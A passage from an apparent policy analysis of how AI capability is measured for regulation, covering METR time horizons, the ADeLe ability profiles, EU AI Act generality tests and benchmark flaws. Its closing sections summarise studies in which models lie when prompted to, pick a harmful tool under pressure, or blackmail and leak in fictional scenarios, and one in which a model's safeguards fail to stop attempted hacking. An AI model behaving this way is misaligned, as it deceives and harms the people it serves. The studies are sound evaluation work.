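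METR's scale is the only one of the four on which a fixed line corresponds to recognisable work. A 24-hour line would cover models that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three working days. A line at half the longest horizon would cover models up to one doubling behind the leader, or about 3.6 months at the current rate. But if the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also applied to the newer tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could correspond to anything from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, models could then cross a fixed line about four months early or late. An error that changed every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect which models a line at half the longest horizon covers, or the doubling time. METR's data therefore support a rule about relative position or the speed of progress better than one about a fixed number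 of hours.

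## Ability profiles instead of a single score

A profile reports several abilities separately, so unlike an average, it can distinguish Model A, which is strong in biology and weak in law, from Model B, its opposite. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for building such profiles (preprint 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026). They rate every test question for what it requires, then use a model's right and wrong answers to estimate how much of each requirement the model can meet.

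### Rating the questions

The method has 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, both of which make it harder without requiring more skill. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

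Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three sample questions per level. For academic knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The same question can have very different levels on different rubrics. For example, in one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

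OpenAI's GPT-4o rated one question against one rubric at a time, reasoning in writing before giving a whole number. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric, with three people on each question, and discussed the larger disagreements. On an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good, the people averaged 0.83 with each other before the discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their final ratings.

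GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people on the project did, though outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A regulator would have to decide whether to let a company's model rate the questions used to judge that company's products.

### From answers to a profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, we take the questions at each level of that demand and discard any that have a higher level on another demand. For example, we discard a question at level 3 for natural science and level 4 for logic, because a wrong answer might be due to the logic. We then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. We repeat this for all 18 demands to get the profile.

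Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that remained for natural science, and its ability there was 4.3. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, its percentage correct would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change that ability either, because the study rates difficulty with rubrics, not by how many models fail.

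Discarding questions doesn't fully isolate an ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves it out of the natural science curve, so the model's weakness in natural science lowers its formal science score.

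The scale also stops too low for the strongest models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models, none of them Claude, and finds that at least one has passed level 5 on every demand. But no question in the set is rated above 5, so those scores are extrapolations. They depend partly on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, a point that gets half the total weight when the curves are fitted. Ranking today's best models would require harder questions and new rubric levels.

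### What well-known benchmarks test

The ratings can also be used to check the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too few levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and lacks specificity if they also require other abilities. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, lacks specificity because it also requires a considerable level of nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of the LiveBench benchmark also lacks specificity. Three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) lack sensitivity because they cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Most of the 20 benchmarks hardly test spatial reasoning or the understanding of other minds.

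A low score on a "reasoning" benchmark may reflect missing knowledge. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight may in practice give it more or less than that.

The 15 models ranged from early OpenAI models to o1, and included several from Meta and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge depended mostly on size and was lower in the small distilled models. Reasoning training improved the models' logic, mathematics and ability to pick out relevant information. It also seemed to improve their understanding of other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

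### Predicting one answer

Suppose a question describes an accident in a laboratory and asks which of four compounds caused the symptoms. An invented model, P, has the abilities in the table. The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a simple formula for the chance of meeting each demand:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

| Demand | Question's level | P's ability | Chance of meeting it |
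|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-science knowledge | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Attention | 2 | 4 | 88% |

Combining the four chances with a geometric mean gives P a 51% chance of answering correctly. Model Q has the same abilities except that its knowledge is 5 and its logic is 3. Its average ability is also 4, but its predicted chance is 63%, because this question needs knowledge more than logic.

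The full formula combines the chances for all 18 demands with the chance of guessing the answer. If the other fourteen demands are 0 and P has an ability of 4 in each, these easy demands raise the prediction for P to 80%. That is much too high if the question requires graduate-level chemistry, which P has only a 12% chance of knowing. In tests on the 15 models, the geometric-mean version's predicted success rates were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

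Zhou and colleagues therefore use a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees. It learns from one model's past results how the 19 ratings relate to success. They compare it with a predictor that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) and with a Llama model fine-tuned to forecast success from the question's text. The table shows the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

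| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had the largest advantage on benchmarks the predictor had never seen, which is the case closest to a regulator's. Their predicted success rates on these benchmarks were off by only about four points. But the results were worse for the reasoning models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

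Much of this predictive power comes from how unusual, long and guessable the questions are, rather than from the mental abilities they require. In the supplement, a predictor that used only those three features scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. A predictor that used six of the 19 ratings scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as high as one that used all 19. The evidence supports rating questions by what they demand, but it doesn't show that 18 is the right number of demands.

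### The argument against factor analysis

Factor analysis is also meant to find the abilities behind test scores, but Zhou and colleagues give several reasons to prefer rubrics. The main one is that the factors depend on which models a researcher includes. This is a small problem in studies of people, because human populations change slowly, but a new generation of models arrives every year. Zhou and colleagues think differences in the models sampled most likely explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found a general one.

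They also object that researchers have to name factors after finding them, whereas a rubric defines an ability in advance. Because factors summarise whole benchmarks, they can't predict whether a model will answer a particular new question correctly. Psychologists rarely build a statistical model from one person's answers because a person, unlike a language model, can't answer 16,000 questions.

These are good reasons to prefer ADeLe for prediction. It still depends on human choices about which abilities get a rubric. Those choices were not arbitrary, since the predictions were worse when Zhou and colleagues used two existing lists of skills with the same kind of simple formula (0.70 and 0.67 at best, compared with 0.76). The scores also depend somewhat on the set of questions, because the choice of benchmarks affects which demands tend to occur together.

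Factor analysis is still useful because it can show whether two abilities vary separately from model to model. Rating questions separately for logic and comprehension shows only that a question can require one without the other. Models that are better at logic might also always be better at comprehension.

### A test for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a broad class of "general-purpose" models, including a small group with systemic risk. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using ADeLe to test whether a model meets this definition. Like the proposal to score high-impact capabilities with principal component analysis, it is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre.

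They start from a list of 14 abilities, inspired partly by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, and keep four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues accept that other selections would be defensible. Theirs leaves out planning, which matters a great deal for agents, and it includes no field of knowledge. A model could therefore qualify even if it answered questions about chemistry or law poorly.

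The tester decides in advance which tools a model may use and excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The remaining models take the tests in whichever form suits them best, such as text or speech. From the results, the tester determines each model's ability in four domains and combines the four abilities into a measure of generality.

### Norming the levels on people

Before combining the domains, Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance. At level 3, for example, about one person in 1,000 would answer correctly. Paid volunteers could calibrate the lower levels on a few hundred questions per domain. But at level 5, testers would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. The proposed workarounds are to extrapolate from the middle levels, use language models to find the hardest questions, and recruit experts. Each makes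 measurement at the top of the scale less direct. Someone also has to choose the reference population.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to norm the levels on the world's population. They gave language models a question, a description of a group of people and that group's success rate, and asked what the rate would be in a larger population. They checked the method on tests where they knew the full sample's success rate. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a public set of reasoning puzzles, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the predictions correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, while the groups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse on that test.

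The results also cast doubt on the scale. ADeLe assumes that each extra level makes success ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues estimate a factor of about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, while for comprehension an extra level made almost no difference. These figures are rough because they depend on the language models' extrapolation. If they are approximately right, though, a 4 in attention and a 4 in comprehension are very different achievements, and both domains count in the proposed test for the AI Act.

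### Means and cut-offs

Burden and colleagues compare three ways of combining the domain scores: the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. For a model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, the arithmetic mean is 5, the geometric mean is 4.56 and the harmonic mean is 4. With a cut-off of 4.5, the model would count as general-purpose under the arithmetic and geometric means but not under the harmonic mean.

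Real models turned out to be much more even. The table shows the nine highest-scoring of the 15.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
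| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |

Whether the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean is used, eight models qualify at a cut-off of 3.0, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The choice of mean matters only if the cut-off falls in the very narrow gap between a model's different means. At 4.10, for example, the 14B model qualifies by the arithmetic and geometric means but not by the harmonic mean. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

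The small differences between the means also suggest that a profile adds little here. The domain scores rise and fall together closely enough that a single index might have sorted these 15 models in much the same way. Profiles would matter more if developers built models with less even abilities, or if the law concerned knowledge in a specific field.

The cut-off has a much larger effect. Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as roughly the point where models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify, but GPT-4o scores only 3.90 in their own results. Llama 3.1 405B also falls below the cut-off, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters meets it. Reasoning training may have made the small model more general, or the four domains may leave out some of what makes the large models general, such as knowledge.

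A regulator could instead set a pass mark for each domain. The model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 would fail a rule that required a 4 in every domain but pass one that required it in three out of four. Burden and colleagues suggest the more lenient rule as one possibility, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. They found that changing the required number of passes by one could change the status of several models.

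They leave the cut-off to the authorities. A cut-off of 4.0 would exclude 11 of the study's 15 models, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's own guidance. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), should count as general-purpose. Every model in the study with a published size has at least a billion parameters, including OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which has 1.3 billion and scores 0.57. A cut-off low enough to include Babbage-002 would include all 15 models.

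## How benchmark scores go wrong as measurements

Capability indices and ability profiles both start from a model's answers to test questions, so any fault in the questions, marking or set-up affects the final number. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. The reviewers, who work at the Joint Research Centre but give their own views, conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models.

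*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) counted how often benchmark designers follow good practice. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that each introduced a language model benchmark at a leading conference.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested or unclear | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
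| Papers with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Papers that offer evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Bean and colleagues left out tests that companies publish outside these conferences, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The figures also describe what designers wrote down, and a benchmark can work well even if the paper introducing it contains no statistics. Judging how much scores are distorted therefore requires cases where the distortion was measured.

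### Contamination

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model's score partly reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to detect this. The researchers gave each of four base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, some solved examples and a question from a benchmark. They then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the official answer.

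Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of the problems. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that contains GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA-Main.

| Base model | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
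| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last. This may be too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, or too lenient, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the question. Either way, the errors are large by legal standards. In the Joint Research Centre's scoring formula, a model that would score 70% on HumanEval without memorization but scores 100% with it gains 0.59 points, more than eleven times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

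The evidence for finished models is less direct. One task was to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden marking program checked vocal ranges that the instructions didn't mention. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. It could have learned standard ranges from choral textbooks, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate also fell from 84% to 68% when testers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, though some of that drop may be because the new versions are harder.

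The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that secrecy blocks only one of five routes by which answers reach a model.

| What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | a public test in the training data | keep the test private |
| The source of the question | published case reports behind a private medical test | write questions that combine several sources |
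| A later outcome | a "forecast" of a discovery that the training data already covers | ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| The pattern | a new word problem on a familiar template | change names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
| An answer found during the test | a bug fix in a project's version history | isolate the test and read the transcripts |

Isolation can fail too, as it did before the Hugging Face hack.

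### Saturation

Suppose two models would answer 96% and 98% of all similar questions correctly. The second makes half as many mistakes, but on a 198-question test it will lead by only about four questions on average. If luck affects the two models independently, the weaker one will score at least as high about 15% of the time.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for features that delay saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but asking for open-ended answers instead of fixed choices made no meaningful difference. Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, though they also tend to be older.

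Adding harder questions makes the differences between models visible again, and item response theory can link the new scores to the old ones. Until then, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), much of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few questions that are still difficult and haven't leaked. A regulator could score models on those questions alone, but chance would affect the scores more because the test would be shorter.

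### Wrong keys and inconsistent marking

Errors in the answer key lower the best models' scores most. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of 198 questions, each with four options. A model that knows every answer scores 94.9%, a loss of about five points. A model that knows 44% of the answers loses only about 1.3 points, because it has fewer correct answers to lose and sometimes picks the wrong option that the key marks as correct. The errors therefore shrink the gap between the two models' scores. A score well above 95% on such a test would suggest that the model had learned the key or shared the question writers' mistakes.

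Marking rules can also change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test how well models rate software vulnerabilities and identify who carried out an attack. The two benchmarks ranked the same ten models very differently. Kendall's tau was 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, which means that roughly 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models were in opposite order. The benchmarks have incompatible rules for finding the answer in a model's text and for handling aliases, so an answer marked correct on one may be marked wrong on the other. They disagreed this much even though a single principal component explained 95% of the variance in scores across the study's tasks, so a large first component evidently doesn't guarantee that two tests of the same skill will rank models similarly.

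Publishing every model's answer to every question would let outsiders find the questions that strong models repeatedly get marked wrong on, and check whether the answer key is wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for such releases. But publication conflicts with secrecy, the main defence against leaks, so a regulator with a private test would need trusted outsiders to check its answer key.

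### Elicitation

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and DeepSeek-R1's misranking show how much the set-up can change a score. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, sketch how smaller handicaps might compound. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning or removing tools. Each downgrade multiplies the score by a fraction, and together they reduce it to 9.9%. The calculation is only an illustration. Six of the fractions are rough estimates from other comparisons, the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model, and multiplying them assumes that the handicaps don't interact.

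Readers often can't correct for the set-up because papers don't describe it. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21% of 524 papers on models capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was on. Angulo and colleagues found that 13% of the documents they audited reported how much effort testers had put into elicitation, though their two coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

A legal test would have to specify the tools, token limit, effort setting and number of attempts. Using the same set-up for every model is fair in one sense, but it may suit some models better than others. Letting each developer choose its best set-up gives scores closer to what a determined user could achieve, but takes more work to check.

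### Outdated models in published studies

Lawmakers who rely on published research may get results for models that have already been surpassed. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Where they could, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The gap grew by about four points a year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common model in papers from early 2026.

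The exact gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place six months before publication. The median gap would have been 3.8 points if they had assumed a year, and 14.8 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.5 points, about three months of progress.

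About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A reader who takes "AI fails at this task" literally will tend to underestimate current models. However, papers with negative findings didn't test noticeably weaker models than papers with positive ones. Authors can help by stating the model version, date and settings, but a regulator who wants to know what today's models can do should repeat the important tests.

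### Narrow coverage

Benchmarks often test less than their names suggest. One example is GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about its use as evidence of logical reasoning. They also note that AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Success on those problems may not carry over to problems with less convenient numbers.

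Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. If they do, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would. But the rankings from reasoning tests agreed with those from knowledge tests about as well as with each other. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a marking format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

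BBQ, a test of social bias, shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading about what it measures. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

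A strong general factor could explain why tests of reasoning and knowledge agree, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove its effect. This matters little to someone who wants a single general score, but lawmakers could not use these tests to show that a law regulates reasoning in particular.

To recover separate abilities from the scores, Kearns extended plain factor analysis so that the number of parameters influences each ability:

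ability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

score = sum of (loading × ability) + test error

Here w is how strongly an ability depends on model size. Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for their S-shaped rise with ability.

The data covered 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. In the plain analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the new analysis, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the change to including model size. However, rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to explain most of the change.

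Kearns then left out one set of puzzles at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the weakest 80% of models to learn how these estimates related to the missing scores, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 using principal components and 3.56 using model size alone. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles. The much larger error from size alone matters more to a regulator, because it suggests that test scores provide information that a model's size doesn't.

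### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Many benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. Epoch AI wrote in August 2026 that most benchmarking still covered fairly narrow work, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems. Its polling found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task, which could reflect habit or company rules as well as the models' limits.

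Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score attempts, so developers can most easily train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks use. Benchmark scores might therefore rise faster than the ability to do work that is hard to score. Epoch AI considers it unclear how well the gains from this training carry over to such work, but thinks they may do so with little loss. METR's time horizons don't resolve this uncertainty, because they also come from checkable tasks.

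Some newer evaluations test realistic work, even though this takes more effort. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing sites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. In Andon Café, an AI agent owns and runs a real café. As a case study, it can reveal failures that a benchmark would miss, but it can't rank thirty models. Regulators could use short automatic tests to choose a few models and then give those models realistic projects.

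Tests that a computer can score may be a better guide to some dangers than to others. A program can verify that a cyberattack worked in a simulated network, but it can't grade many of the steps involved in helping someone through months of laboratory work.

### Sampling error

Even a flawless test contains only some of the questions that it could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all similar questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of

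√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-4o answered 44% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, so the standard error of its score is √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 37% to 51%.

In the Joint Research Centre's formula, a change of one standard error on this benchmark shifts the overall score by about 0.12, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The same error affects the illustrative 40% cut-off, so a model whose true rate is 44% would score below it about 14% of the time.

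Running the test three times, as the proposal requires, averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,500 questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) has 899 and couldn't reliably separate models whose scores were less than about two points apart.

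Comparing two models directly is more precise, because both answer the same questions. GPT-4o led Mistral Large by about four of 198 questions, or two points. Suppose they disagreed on 40 questions, with GPT-4o right on 22 and Mistral Large on 18. The standard error of the lead would be √40 ÷ 198, or 3.2 points, compared with about 5 if they had answered different sets of questions. The lead is smaller than its standard error, so the test doesn't establish which model is better. A law that set a threshold between their scores would need more questions or a rule for uncertain cases.

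### When rankings are enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a regulator often needs only to rank models, and that the ranking may be right even when the scores are wrong. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing benchmark scores from their other results. The predictions correctly ordered 92% of pairs of models that were at least five points apart on a benchmark, and 88% of pairs at least two points apart.

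Models' ranking on a test can also match their ranking on real events. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes at a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and the same five models led both lists. The correlation depends heavily on two changes involving US banks, and falls to 0.73 without them. One model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on real changes, because the real-change scores of the models ranked fourth to eighth were very close.

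*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly kept their places when the tests and scoring methods changed, while those in the middle moved most.

Faults that affect all models alike, such as strict marking, tend to preserve the models' ranking. Contamination can reverse the ranking because it helps some models more than others, as it did with ERNIE. Elicitation can also reverse it.

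A ranking is therefore enough for a rule that compares models with the current leaders, if the cutoff falls in a wide gap and the regulator has controlled for leaks and differences in set-up. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities makes this kind of comparison. A ranking works less well for a rule that covers a fixed number of models, since a company could fill a top-five list with versions of its own model. It is no use for a rule about a fixed level of danger, because the order could be the same whether all the models could help someone build a weapon or none could.

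## Whether a general score can decide legal duties

A score that ranks models correctly may still be a poor basis for law. The case for attaching legal duties to measured general capability rests on four premises:

1. Danger rises with general capability.
2. The developer and the regulator know the score by the time the duty has to begin.
3. The score stays accurate even though companies gain or lose by it.
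4. A regulator can apply it predictably enough for companies to know which duties they have.

Training compute has to meet the same conditions, so the useful question is where a score does better.

### Hazardous knowledge

The best-known evidence on danger comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, the model's position on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results of many safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. They could also estimate training compute for most of the models.

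| What a high score means | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Resists hand-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacks hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Lacks hazardous knowledge of chemistry | −0.81 | −0.83 |
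| Lacks hazardous knowledge of cyberattacks | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing".

The last three rows matter most to a regulator. Models with higher capability scores also did better on the test of hazardous knowledge, which covers information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The argument for a general score requires this correlation. But the test is multiple-choice, and exam scores tend to correlate with each other whether or not a model could guide someone through an attack. Compute also tracked hazardous knowledge at least as closely as the capability score did, so the study gives a regulator no reason to prefer the score to compute. However,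 the study's models predate reasoning training, which has since made models with equal compute differ more in ability.

In newer results, how well a general score tracks hacking ability depends on which test a regulator picks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published scores for seven models from 2025. They ranged only from 85.5% to 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a hacking test. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had the lowest exam score and the second-highest hacking score. Cybench scores correlate at about 0.27 with MMLU-Pro and 0.74 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, and the exam scores were bunched near the ceiling. Still, an index built from agent tasks would probably track hacking ability better than one built from exams.

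### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also deliberately change a specific danger. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general programming skill. It did this because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

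*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, so the share of failures doubled. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A regulator who looked only at the coding score could not have told from it that Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability.

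The same figures also support the link between danger and general capability. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's gain despite the filtering. Without a coding score for the uncut version, it is hard to tell how much general ability the filtering removed.

A model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its skill. In a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing bodies, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 was much less skilled than the leading American models. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 software flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average. But the testers had switched off the American models'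 safeguards, which are active in the public versions. A capability score measured this way shows what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A general score is a weaker guide to how a model behaves than to what it can do. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy (whether a model knows the facts) separately from honesty (whether it avoids stating things it believes to be false when a prompt gives it a reason to lie). Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

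Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave models two tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name made the harm obvious, and 59.3% of the time when the name was innocent, though its description still included a warning about the consequences. The researchers found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to how often it chose the harmful tool.

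In some tests the more capable models behaved worse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured the general knowledge of about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Results for newer models show a weaker relationship between capability and behavior. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) covers 15 models. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the highest capability score, but its average for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

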